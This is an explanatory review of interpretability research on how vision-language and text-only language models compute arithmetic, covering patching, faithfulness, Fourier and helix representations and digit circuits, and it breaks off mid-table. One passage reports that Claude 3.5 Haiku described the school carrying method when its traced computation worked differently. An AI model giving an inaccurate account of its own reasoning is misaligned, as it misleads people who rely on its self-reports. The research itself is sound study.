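# Arithmetic circuits in vision-language models: whether they can be found, and how they compare with those of text-only models

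## How an image enters a language model, and what counts as a circuit

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text. It answers 52 whether it receives "17 + 35" as typed text or as a picture, where the numbers are only pixels. Some part of the network must read the digits and some part must add them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks work inside, want to isolate those parts and learn whether the same ones add typed numbers and numbers in pictures. They call a small set of parts that does a particular job a circuit.

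Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) ask in *Beyond the Readout* whether a model has one internal concept of number for both images and text or separate mechanisms for each. They switched off the model's thinking mode and told it to print only the result, so it had to do the addition inside the network. Otherwise, it might have worked through the sum step by step in its output.

The question also has a practical side, since the two inputs are not equally reliable. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2-7B-VL, an open model from Alibaba, got 99.2% of typed arithmetic problems right and 67.6% of drawn ones.

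### From pixels to the answer

Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, is a convenient example. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) used the 4-billion-parameter version. The model resizes the picture to 896 × 896 pixels and cuts it into 4,096 patches of 14 × 14 pixels. An image encoder, a separate network of roughly 400 million parameters, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). The encoder combines information across patches, so the vector for a patch containing part of the "3" can also reflect what is next to the "3".

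In *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the next steps are pooling and projection. Pooling averages neighbouring vectors, leaving a 16 × 16 grid of 256 vectors. An adapter, here a single linear projection, then converts each vector to the width the language model uses. The resulting 256 vectors are the visual tokens.

Each visual token covers a 56 × 56 pixel square of the resized picture. These squares don't necessarily line up with the characters, so a digit may spread over several visual tokens or share one with its neighbour. When a sum is typed instead, the models in these experiments split its numbers into single digits, so the "3" of "35" has its own position.

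Visual tokens and text tokens enter the decoder, which is the language model itself, as one sequence. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the decoder has 34 layers. A text token can use information only from tokens that come before it, but visual tokens in Gemma 3 can use information from one another in both directions. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last token of the prompt into a score for every token in the vocabulary. For "17 + 35", "5", the first digit of 52, should score highest. The model then runs again with the "5" added to the sequence and outputs "2". In principle, it could output the "5" without having computed the "2".

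*Qwen2-VL* (Qwen Team, 2024) introduced a model in which the number of visual tokens varies with the image's resolution, and *Pixtral 12B* (2024) describes one that takes images at their natural resolution and aspect ratio. Some encoders stay frozen while the language model trains, so the language model has to learn to use the image vectors the encoder already produces. This is true of Gemma 3, according to *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), and of the models in *Ministral 3* (2026), which use a 410-million-parameter encoder copied from an earlier model.

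Gemma 4 12B, the model that Juan and colleagues studied most closely, has no image encoder. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes one large matrix multiplication in its place. The model multiplies raw patches of 48 × 48 pixels by the matrix, adds information about their position in the picture, and passes them to the decoder, which must then process the image as well as the text. To find the layers where this happens, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, ran 797 photographs through the model with blank, matching and mismatched captions and compared the image vectors layer by layer. The caption made almost no difference up to layer 12 of 48, but after that the vectors diverged quickly. Harwath and colleagues conclude that the early layers behave like an encoder, although the model was not built with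 one. They tested photographs, so it is an assumption that the model processes drawn sums in the same way.

In Gemma 3, much of the digit reading may be finished before the decoder's first layer. Gemma 4 12B reads digits and adds them in the same stack of layers, so a search of that stack for parts that respond to numbers in images will find parts that read digits as well as any that add.

| Model | How a picture gets in | Who used it for arithmetic |
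|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-VL | Encoder; number of visual tokens varies | Nikankin and colleagues |
| Pixtral-12B | Encoder; natural resolution | Nikankin and colleagues |
| Gemma-3-12B | Frozen encoder; 256 visual tokens | Nikankin and colleagues |
| Gemma-3-4B | Frozen encoder; 256 visual tokens | Yang and colleagues |
| Gemma 4 12B | No encoder; one matrix | Juan and colleagues |
| Ministral 3 14B | Frozen encoder from an earlier model | Juan and colleagues, as a replication |

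(Designers can also put vision-only modules inside the decoder, an option that *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) compares with the others, but none of these models has them.)

The decoders were also trained differently. Nikankin and colleagues point out that Qwen2-7B-VL's decoder began with the weights of a text-only language model, so it could presumably add typed numbers before it received any images. The simplest way to learn addition from images would then be to convert drawn digits into a form the existing adder accepts. Gemma 3's decoder was trained on images from the start, so it could have developed either one adder for both kinds of input or a separate adder for each. These histories suggest what to look for, but they don't establish whether either model shares an adder between text and images.

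### Heads, neurons and the residual stream

At every token position the decoder maintains one vector, the residual stream. A layer reads the vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back. If h is the vector at one position after a given layer, then

h(new) = h(old) + attention output + MLP output

where MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, the second of the two blocks in each layer. It follows that the vector at any depth is a sum of everything that earlier layers wrote, and *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* names this property as the one that lets researchers extract circuits. One can ask what a single term of the sum contributed. In Gemma 4 12B the vector has 3,840 entries, and typed and drawn sums both go through it.

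The attention block consists of attention heads, the only components of the decoder that copy information from one position to another. For the model to print a "5" at the final position, heads must have carried information about both 17 and 35 there, either directly or through other positions.

The MLP block works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the residual stream and multiplies a fixed vector by it. The MLP's output is the sum of these products. So a neuron that activates for sums in the fifties, for example, can raise the score of "5".

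Nikankin and colleagues define a component as a whole attention head or a single MLP neuron at a particular position, so the same head at two positions counts as two components. They define a circuit as a minimal subset of connected components that performs the computation for a task. Because a picture has more tokens than a typed sum, circuits for images tend to be larger when counted this way, even if the computation is no more complicated.

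### Patching, ablation and faithfulness

The basic experiment for finding out which components matter is activation patching. It uses two prompts that differ in one number, such as "17 + 35" and "17 + 45". The answers are 52 and 62, so the first token the model should print is "5" for one and "6" for the other. The logit difference, which is the score (logit) of "5" minus the score of "6", measures how strongly the model favors one over the other.

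Researchers first run the model on "17 + 45" and store the activation of every component. They then run it on "17 + 35", replacing one component's activation with the stored one. If the logit difference drops sharply, the component was carrying information that depends on whether the second number is 35 or 45. If the logit difference barely changes, the component may be irrelevant, or other components may have compensated. The procedure is the same for pictures, except that the inputs are two images that differ in one digit.

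A single pair of prompts can't reveal every relevant component. Both prompts contain 17, so patching between them can't identify a component that only reads the 17. Nikankin and colleagues therefore draw the second prompt at random, requiring only that its answer differ, and average over many pairs. They use 1,000 arithmetic prompts for each kind of input and set aside a quarter of them for testing. Positions also have to match across prompts. All their typed problems use two-digit numbers, which keeps the units digit of the first number in the same place. There are far too many components to patch one at a time, so they estimate the effects with gradients, using a method called attribution patching with integrated gradients.

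They measure the effect only on the first token of the answer, and they check that this token differs between the two prompts. For a two-digit answer, that token is the tens digit, so they would exclude a pair of prompts whose answers are 52 and 57. The resulting circuit is strictly a circuit for the first digit, and it may or may not include the components that determine the second.

Patching disturbs one component at a time and gives each a score. The highest-scoring components make up a candidate circuit, which researchers then test by ablation. They leave the candidate alone and give every component outside it the activation it had on the other prompt ("17 + 45"). Any remaining preference for "5" over "6" must come through the circuit. Researchers could also set the outside components to zero, but activations from a real prompt stay closer to what the network normally produces.

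Faithfulness puts a number on the outcome. Write LD for the logit difference:

$$F = \frac{LD_{\text{circuit}} - LD_{\text{none}}}{LD_{\text{full}} - LD_{\text{none}}}$$

LD_full is the value for the untouched model, LD_none the value with every component ablated, and LD_circuit the value with everything except the circuit ablated. Suppose, with invented figures, that LD_full is 5 points in favour of "5", LD_none is 1 and LD_circuit is 4.2. Then F = (4.2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 3.2 / 4 = 0.8. The plain ratio 4.2 / 5 would give 0.84, but it includes the 1 point that was there without the circuit. In practice LD_none may well be negative, since the overwritten network tends towards "6", but the formula still works. The reported faithfulness is the average over all test pairs.

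Nikankin and colleagues take the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of over 80%, so the invented circuit would just miss the threshold. In Qwen2-7B-VL, 1% of the components were enough for typed arithmetic and 3% for drawn arithmetic. Such small fractions show that the method picks out something real. But the score measures how closely the circuit reproduces the model's behavior, including its mistakes, and up to a fifth of the preference could still come from components outside the circuit. The score also doesn't show how the components arrive at the digit, so even a circuit that scores 0.95 might add in a way nobody understands.

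### What it means to have found a circuit

Papers that report finding an arithmetic circuit can make quite different claims, and distinguishing those claims resolves some of the apparent disagreement between the papers.

A claim about where a model does a computation specifies components and positions, and faithfulness is the natural test for it. Nikankin and colleagues make such claims about a whole task, either typed arithmetic in general or drawn arithmetic in general.

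A claim about *which features take part* is about what the network responds to, e.g. the shape of a drawn "3" as opposed to the number three. Because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, Yang and colleagues train transcoders, sparse networks that imitate the MLP layers through features that people can try to interpret. They trace how these features affect one another in an attribution graph, and human experts then group features with similar functions. Yang and colleagues call the simplified graph a circuit. It explains the output for a given input, unlike a set of heads and neurons that serves a thousand prompts. They test it by changing features and inspecting the effect on the output, without a faithfulness score.

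Other claims concern which quantity the network represents. Juan and colleagues look for a causal subspace, a small set of directions in the residual stream where replacing the coordinates with those from another problem changes the answer to that problem's answer. If the model was going to answer 52, and inserting the coordinates from a sum that equals 71 makes it answer 71, those directions hold the result in a form that the model uses. However, they swap the coordinates at the final position after layer 43 of 48, when most of the computation is over, so the test cannot identify the components that did the addition.

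These claims can all be true together. Two separate sets of neurons could add typed and drawn numbers and write the total in the same form. Or one set of neurons could add both, even if typed and drawn digits are encoded in features that have nothing in common.

The views below rely on different claims in this list. Nikankin and colleagues hold that models use different components for images and text, but that these components do largely the same work. Yang and colleagues hold that the model computes sums shown in images partly with visual features. Juan and colleagues argue that images and text share one representation of number in different coordinates. A sceptic can accept most of the measurements behind all three views and still deny that anyone has isolated a complete arithmetic circuit.

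## How text-only language models do arithmetic

Researchers largely agree on which layers of a text-only language model process the numbers in a problem such as 36 + 59, when information about those numbers reaches the final token position, and which layers produce the answer, 95. They disagree about how those layers do the addition.

The sum 36 + 59 is a useful test of the rival accounts because it needs a carry. The tens digits add up to 8, but the answer begins with 9, so every account has to explain where the extra ten comes from.

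### The route from the numbers to the answer

In an early study, *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) traced how information moves through a language model as it does arithmetic. They worked mainly with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and gave it questions such as "How much is 25 plus 7?" after two solved examples. They used activation patching, replacing the output of a whole attention or MLP block at one token with its output from a different question. They then measured how far the model's probabilities moved from the original answer to the other question's answer.

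The blocks with large effects were the first-layer MLP at the tokens of the two numbers and, at the last token, the attention blocks of layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20. Stolfo and colleagues inferred that the first layers process the numbers, attention carries information about them to the end of the prompt, and late MLPs turn it into a result.

A block could have a large effect because it produces the result or only because it passes on the two numbers. To distinguish these cases, Stolfo and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of questions that have the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A block that carries the numbers should still have an effect, because the numbers differ, but one that carries the result should not. In GPT-J, the MLPs in the upper half of the network at the last token accounted for 40.2% of the total effect of all MLPs (on a logarithmic scale)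 when the answers differed, and 4.4% when they were the same. The pattern for attention barely changed. In Pythia 2.8B, another open model, the MLP figures were 43.2% and 5.8%.

They also gave GPT-J a task in which it only had to repeat a number from the prompt. The late MLPs accounted for 8.7% on that task, so printing a number doesn't fully explain their large share in arithmetic. When fine-tuning brought Pythia 2.8B to about 40% accuracy on questions with three numbers, its late MLPs' share on those questions rose from 13.5% to 24.7%.

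Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, found a much sharper handover from the earlier tokens to the last one. Yan tested Llama-3-8B, a 32-layer model from Meta that has a single token for every number up to 1,000, so it can output a three-digit answer in one step. It got about 99% of the sums right. Yan took the residual stream from one sum and inserted it into a second, either at the last token only or at all the other tokens. Up to layer 16, a swap at the last token never produced the first sum's answer, while a swap at all the other tokens did so about 99% of the time. From layer 17 on, the results were reversed.

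Yan then switched attention off from a given layer upwards. Accuracy fell to roughly zero when this started at layer 17, but stayed at 99.9% or more when it started at layer 18. These results suggest that the attention block of layer 17 is the last one the model needs, although Yan's text also gives the boundary as layer 16. After that block, the MLPs do the rest of the computation at a single position.

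This is more precise than the earlier picture, but it doesn't show that the addition is finished by layer 17. The vector at the last position could still hold 36 and 59 separately, with later MLPs adding them, and Yan's swaps would give the same results. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) trained linear classifiers to read the answer from the same model's residual stream. The classifiers were accurate only at the final position, and only from about layer 16. The answer therefore becomes readable at about the depth where the numbers arrive, so one has to look for the addition in the MLPs from there on.

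### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, also the first author of *Same Task, Different Circuits*, and his colleagues argue that these MLPs contain no addition algorithm. On their account, the model has a large collection of simple rules that each favour a range of plausible answers, and more rules strongly favour the right answer than any other. They call this a bag of heuristics.

They studied Llama3-8B in most detail, and also Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The prompts were bare expressions such as "226 - 68 =", and they kept only those that the model got right. The circuit they found has a few attention heads, each of which copies information from one position to the last, and most of the MLPs. Its faithfulness was 0.96 on average over the four basic operations. (They measured it with the score of the correct answer alone and not with a logit difference, so it isn't directly comparable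 with the figures in *Same Task, Different Circuits*.)

They then patched neurons one at a time. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep faithfulness high in the middle and late layers. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for each operation were important only for that one, so they treat addition, subtraction, multiplication and division as four circuits.

Nikankin and colleagues plotted neurons' activations against every pair of input numbers to see what each neuron responds to. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and the vector it adds to the residual stream raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to a range of values for one input, to an even first number, or to results that leave a certain remainder when divided by a particular number. Neurons that depend on both inputs tend to raise the scores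 of answers directly, while those that depend on one input often add information that later layers use.

Suppose a model is adding 36 and 59, and one group of neurons responds to sums from 90 to 99, another to odd sums and another to multiples of 5. Each group raises the scores of many numbers, but 95 is the only one that all three raise. There is no carrying step, because no neuron works on the tens digits alone.

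The evidence for this comes from classifying neurons and then disabling them. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. It counted a match when the prompts that activated a neuron overlapped sufficiently with those the rule covers. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers drew up the list of rules after looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that the categories are human ones. Disabling neurons provided stronger, causal evidence. When the researchers disabled all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the prompts that the rule covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other prompts fell by less. Disabling the neurons whose rules applied to a particular prompt also did far more damage than disabling the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply.

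The sums the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, although the researchers had expected mistakes on sums that few rules cover. The neurons' combined contribution to the correct answer, however, was slightly smaller for the sums it got wrong.

The account doesn't explain how a neuron comes to respond to sums from 90 to 99. To do that, the neuron must already combine information about 36 and 59, which depends on how the model represents the two numbers.

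### Waves, a helix and a clock

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that models represent numbers partly through waves. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of numbers up to 260, until it got 99.74% of unseen sums right. They then converted the output of each attention and MLP block into scores for each number from 0 to 520, and used Fourier analysis to split the scores into waves of different lengths.

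The strongest waves had periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, along with some very long ones. A wave with a period of 2 peaks at either all even numbers or all odd ones, and a wave with a period of 10 peaks at numbers that share a last digit. The very long waves are high for all numbers of roughly the right size. For 36 + 59, the long waves would peak somewhere near 95, the period-2 wave at odd numbers, the period-5 wave at multiples of 5 and the period-10 wave at numbers ending in 5. Their sum peaks at 95. The long waves can be imprecise because the short ones distinguish between nearby numbers.

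Zhou and colleagues tested this by filtering waves out of the blocks' outputs. The table gives the accuracy that remained.

| Waves removed | From MLPs | From attention | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 35.9% | 99.1% | 5.9% |
| Short | 98.1% | 78.4% | 27.1% |

Without long waves in the MLPs, the model's answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, but the last digit was still right. Without short waves in attention, the answers were off by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly estimate the size of the sum, while attention mainly works out the last digit.

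The waves seem to come from pretraining on ordinary text. Models trained only on addition didn't develop them, and GPT-2-small trained this way reached only 53.95% accuracy. With number embeddings (the vectors a model first uses to represent its tokens) taken from a pretrained model and kept fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found similar waves in models without any fine-tuning on arithmetic, namely GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They describe the vector for a number n as

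$$h(n) = C\,\big[\,n,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{T}\,\big]\quad\text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

where C is a matrix fitted to the model. There is one coordinate that grows steadily with n, and a cosine and a sine for each of the four periods, which makes nine coordinates in all. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle, like the hand of a dial that goes round once every T numbers. A line and a single circle together trace a helix, so they call the whole structure a generalized helix.

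To check that GPT-J uses these coordinates, they ran it on one sum, replaced the vector for the first number with one from a second sum, and measured how much the score of the second sum's answer rose. The real vector raised it by 8.34. The nine-coordinate helix approximation raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for nine coordinates chosen by principal component analysis and 3.09 for a polynomial. So the helix reproduces most of the real vector's effect on addition, though it did worse than principal component analysis on three other tasks, including integer division.

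If numbers are positions on dials, a model can add them by turning the hands. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, after earlier work on small networks trained to add on a cycle. For 36 + 59 it goes like this:

| Period | 36, in turns | 59, in turns | Total | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | It is odd |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 1, the same as 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
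| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 1 1/2, the same as 1/2 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | It is 95 or 195 |

On the period-10 dial, six tenths of a turn plus nine tenths is one and a half turns, so the hand points to 5. The steadily growing coordinate distinguishes 95 from 195. No carry is needed because the period-100 dial doesn't split the numbers into digits. In principle, the period-100 dial and the growing coordinate would be enough, but neighbouring numbers on that dial are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error would give 94 or 96. The period-10 dial helps prevent this because its neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart.

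Kantamneni and Tegmark assigned the steps of addition in GPT-J to different layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices that represent the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into scores for the answer. Twenty of the 448 heads accounted for 83.9% of the effect of all the heads, and only four of those twenty could have helped build the sum, so MLPs must do most of the addition.

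They didn't manage to find the rotation itself. Turning one hand by the angle of another requires multiplication:

$$\cos(x + y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

On the period-10 dial, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324 degrees. The formula gives (−0.81 × 0.81) − (−0.59 × −0.59), which is about −1, the cosine of 180 degrees. But a neuron in GPT-J takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to it, so it isn't obvious how the network multiplies a quantity that depends on 36 by one that depends on 59. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses identities like this one, but say they couldn't isolate the computation.

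The evidence is also weakest for the model that adds most accurately. Llama3.1-8B got 98.0% of the sums right, compared with 80.5% for GPT-J, but the helix for the sum had less causal effect in Llama3.1-8B than in GPT-J. The paper suggests that the different design of Llama3.1-8B's MLPs may be responsible.

### One digit at a time

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, report that models handle the units, tens and hundreds digits separately and in parallel, with a different group of MLP neurons for each place. They found this even in models that read 347 as one token, whose input therefore doesn't separate the digits.

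They looked for neurons whose activation depends on the digits in one place. A neuron belongs to the units group if it responds similarly to 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211, which all have 7 + 1 in the units, and differently to sums with other units digits. They then transplanted the activations of a whole group from one sum into another. For example, 347 + 231 = 578 and 261 + 512 = 773. If the units group works independently, transplanting its activations from the second sum into the first should change the first answer from 578 to 573.

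Llama 3 8B printed exactly the intended mixture in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The corresponding figures for Llama 3 70B were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. These figures use the selection threshold that worked best for each group, so they are on the high side. They still show that one can change a single digit without changing the others, which would be hard to explain if the model only handled the sum as a whole.

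These groups are very large for circuits, though. On average, 60.3% of the MLP neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B belonged to one of them, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed 1.5% for addition in the same model. The two figures measure different things, because Nikankin and colleagues looked for the fewest neurons that keep the model working, while Baeumel and colleagues collected every neuron that is sufficiently sensitive to a digit. Many of the neurons in this larger set may respond to the units digit but contribute little to the answer.

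The account is weakest on sums that involve carrying, like 36 + 59. The main experiments excluded carries. In a follow-up, Baeumel and colleagues took the units neurons from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12, and transplanted them into 347 + 231. If the units neurons passed on the carry, the answer should have become 582. Instead it moved mostly towards 572, which has the new units digit but no carry. For 36 + 59, this would mean that the units neurons supply the 5, the tens neurons supply 3 + 5 = 8, and something else turns the 8 into a 9. They conclude that a separate mechanism, which they haven't located, probably handles carries. The result would also fit if the tens neurons themselves took account of the units digits, since the experiment left those neurons unchanged.

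Yan's work on Llama-3-8B gives another reason to doubt that the digits are fully independent. Yan found directions in the residual stream that control one digit of the answer, so that moving the vector there along one of them turns, for example, 423 into 453. But these directions depend on the digit to the left. A direction that changes the tens digit when the hundreds digit is 4 mostly fails when the hundreds digit is 7. When Yan found directions for the same sum of units digits using different tens digits, their average cosine similarity was 0.94 at layer 17 (1 means identical) and only 0.41 by layer 28.

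The change follows a pattern, however. Yan computed a rotation that maps one set of directions onto the other, and using it made the edits work again. A random rotation didn't help. So each digit in Llama-3-8B can be edited separately, but the directions to edit depend on the neighbouring digit. That fits the results of Baeumel and colleagues, whose transplants succeeded often but far from always.

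### A rough sum and an exact last digit

Researchers at Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. They used the method from *Circuit Tracing*, which produces the same kind of transcoder-based attribution graph that Yang and colleagues apply to images.

The graph has two parallel paths. On the first, the model works with approximate sizes. Features for adding something near 57 lead to a feature for numbers near 36 and near 60, which leads to one for a sum near 92. On the second, the model works with exact last digits. Features for a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which leads to one for a sum ending in 5. The researchers compare such features to entries in a memorised table of one-digit sums. The two paths then combine to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

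There is again no explicit carry. The rough sum already includes the extra ten, since it comes from the approximate size of the whole numbers and not from their tens digits. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method, with a carried 1. That description doesn't match the graph, which is a good reason not to rely on a model's own explanation of its arithmetic.

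They tested the table feature outside plain sums. It was also active in a journal citation where the model had to predict a year, apparently by adding a volume number to the year before the journal began. When they replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit. The main weakness is that the graph describes a substitute for the model, in which transcoders only approximate the MLPs. The method also doesn't explain why attention heads attend to one token and not another.

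### Which accounts can be true together

Much of the disagreement is about the level of description. Nikankin and colleagues would describe a neuron that responds when the sum is a multiple of 5 as following a rule, while Zhou and colleagues would describe it as contributing to a period-5 wave. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their wave formula to the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons. When they replaced the real inputs with the fitted values, the neurons kept roughly 75% of their performance. In a small sample of neurons, Baeumel and colleagues found one for even results in the units group and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group. They suggest that such rules may be pieces of the digit circuits. The two paths in Claude correspond quite closely to long and short waves.

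Models' mistakes fit this family of accounts. Zhou and colleagues found that, in models without fine-tuning, 93% of GPT-J's wrong answers and all of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's were off by a multiple of 10. A model that handles the last digit separately from the answer's size would make such mistakes, but so would a model with separate digit circuits or one that dropped a carry, so the mistakes don't help to choose between these explanations.

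Researchers disagree about what attention does. Zhou and colleagues give it the main role in working out the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark find that attention mostly moves numbers around and that MLPs do the adding, as Stolfo and colleagues and Yan also found. The results may differ because the models did, and the GPT-2-XL model in Zhou and colleagues' study had been fine-tuned on addition. The filter they used may also have removed the last digits of the two input numbers while attention was carrying them. The MLPs would then lack the information they need to get the last digit right, and attention would appear to compute something that it only transports. On balance, the evidence suggests that MLPs do the adding.

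The other conflict is about whether the model has an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues describe a "bag of heuristics", an unordered collection of rules, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a procedure with stages. Some evidence supports the stages. In GPT-J, the output of MLPs 14 to 18 affects the answer mostly through later layers, while from layer 19 more of the effect is direct. But this evidence isn't decisive, because a bag of heuristics also contains neurons that feed later layers.

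The helix for the sum doesn't establish that the models use the Clock either, though Kantamneni and Tegmark regard it as compelling evidence for the Clock in all three models. A model that represents every number as a helix will probably represent the answer as one too, however it arrived at the answer. A memorised table with the entry "6 and 9 give 5" would put the hand of the period-10 dial in the same place as a rotation would.

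Evidence about the intermediate step would help distinguish a rotation from a lookup table. One could set the dial for the first number halfway between 6 and 7, a position that no whole number has. A rotation should then leave the dial for the answer halfway between 5 and 6, whereas a table would more likely settle on one entry or give a muddled result. Until someone isolates that step, the best-supported description is that models represent both a number's approximate size and its remainders, that many MLP neurons, each responding to a simple pattern, combine these at the final position, and that the last digit is partly separate from the rest. Whether this combination counts as an algorithm is an open question.

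### Whole numbers and single digits

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that read and write a number such as 36 as one token. The vision-language models in the experiments on drawn sums use a separate token for each digit. Nikankin and colleagues warn that their analysis might give different results for such models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark note that these models need an additional way to combine the digits. In Gemma 4, which uses single-digit tokens, Juan and colleagues found that Fourier directions play only a weak causal role.

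The closest evidence comes from Baeumel and colleagues, who tested Gemma 2 9B, a text-only relative of the Gemma models. When the model begins to answer a three-digit sum, it only has to print the hundreds digit. They found a group for the hundreds digit that made up 70 to 90% of the MLP neurons per layer, a tens group that was large in layers 28 to 31 and then shrank drastically, and no units group. They interpret this as the model working out the digit it is about to print and checking the next digit to the right for a possible carry.

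To produce the 9 in 95, such a model must account for the carry from 6 + 9, but an estimate near 92, like Claude's, would give the right digit. Nikankin and colleagues' text and image circuits are for the first digit, so they may contain mostly the part of addition that handles size and carries, and little of the period-10 dial or the table of last digits.

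## First view: images and text use different components for the same work

A vision-language model could compute 17 + 35 with one set of attention heads and neurons when the sum is typed, and another set when it is shown in an image. Nikankin and colleagues made the most detailed case for this at NeurIPS 2025. They isolated a circuit for each format and found that the two shared few components. Swapping parts between the circuits did little harm, except at the positions that hold the numbers. This suggests that different components do much the same job.

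### Patching with pictures

Activation patching needs a second input that changes the answer and as little else as possible. In a typed sum, one can replace 35 with 45. The right change to a photograph is less obvious. *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit, Pandey and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the first causal tracing tool for a vision-language model, used random noise.

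Palit and colleagues studied BLIP, an older kind of model in which one network encodes the image, a second reads the question while attending to the image vectors, and a third writes a one-word answer. They multiplied all 577 image vectors by noise, which made the answer wrong. Then they restored the internal state at one token and one layer at a time, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. Restoring the state had a clear effect only in the last of the question encoder's 12 layers and in the last three layers of the answer decoder. They suggest that the image may not matter until the end, or that the last layers may override what earlier ones did.

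All of this concerned questions about colour, because BLIP got 80.23% of those right and only 3.27% of the counting questions. (It tended to count in digits, while the dataset expected words.)

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, attribute the odd result to the noise instead. They replaced it with pairs of real photographs that differ in one respect, such as a puppy and a goat, each lying on grass. In BLIP's MLPs, these pairs pointed to the middle layers, whereas noise again pointed only to the last one. Noisy vectors are unlike anything the network normally receives, so its reaction to them may be weak evidence of how it handles real images. The newer method suits pictures of sums very well, because "17 + 35" and "17 + 45" differ in a single digit, while two photographs of animals usually differ in their backgrounds too.

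Golovanevsky and colleagues also changed the text of their questions and compared the effects with those of changing the image. One of the models they tested was LLaVA, whose decoder, like those of the models in the arithmetic experiments, takes visual and text tokens in one sequence. Seven of LLaVA's attention heads had unusually large effects on every task, whether the image or the text had changed. The model may use these heads for both images and text, or they may matter because they combine the two, since every prompt contained both a picture and a question. To find out whether a model uses the same components for numbers in pictures and numbers in text, researchers have to give it the same problem in both forms.

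### Two versions of every problem

Nikankin and colleagues did this for five tasks: counting objects, doing arithmetic with two numbers, giving the colour of an object from its place in a row, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging the mood of a scene. In each task, the model receives either a text or an image, followed by the same question. For arithmetic, the image shows the expression in large black characters on a white background, and the question asks for the result as a single number.

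The expressions include sums such as 56 + 14 and products such as 10 × 48. In text-only models, different operations rely partly on different neurons. The arithmetic circuits here average over several operations, so a neuron that matters only for sums will get a lower score than it would in a study of addition alone.

To score the components, Nikankin and colleagues used attribution patching with integrated gradients. This method estimates the effect of a patch from the gradient, i.e. the rate at which the logit difference changes as a component's activation changes. The score of a component u is

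$$E(u) = \left|\,(a'_u - a_u)\cdot\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\frac{\partial LD_i}{\partial a_u}\,\right|$$

Here a is the component's activation on the original prompt ("17 + 35"), a′ is its activation on the other prompt ("17 + 45"), and LD is the logit difference between "5" and "6".

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 on the first prompt and 5 on the second. If the logit difference falls by 0.3 for each unit increase in activation, replacing the 2 with the 5 should lower the logit difference by about 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so the neuron's score is 0.9.

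The sum has five terms because a single gradient can be a poor estimate of a neuron's effect. If "5" is already far ahead of "6", a small change to a neuron may have almost no effect, although a full replacement would have a large one. Nikankin and colleagues therefore average the gradients at five points on the way from the second prompt's input vectors to the first's. In the example, the five gradients might be −0.1, −0.2, −0.3, −0.5 and −0.4, which average −0.3. Each calculation gives a gradient for every component at once, so five calculations score the whole network for one pair of prompts.

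The vertical bars mean that only the size of the effect counts, so a component that pushes the model towards the wrong answer can score as high as one that helps.

Nikankin and colleagues average the scores over many prompts, rank the components, and test the top 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%, then larger shares in steps of one percentage point. They stop at the first circuit with faithfulness above 80%. Their results for arithmetic are as follows.

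| Model | Form | Accuracy of the full model | Share of components in the circuit | Faithfulness of the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-VL | Typed | 99.2% | 1% | 86.0% |
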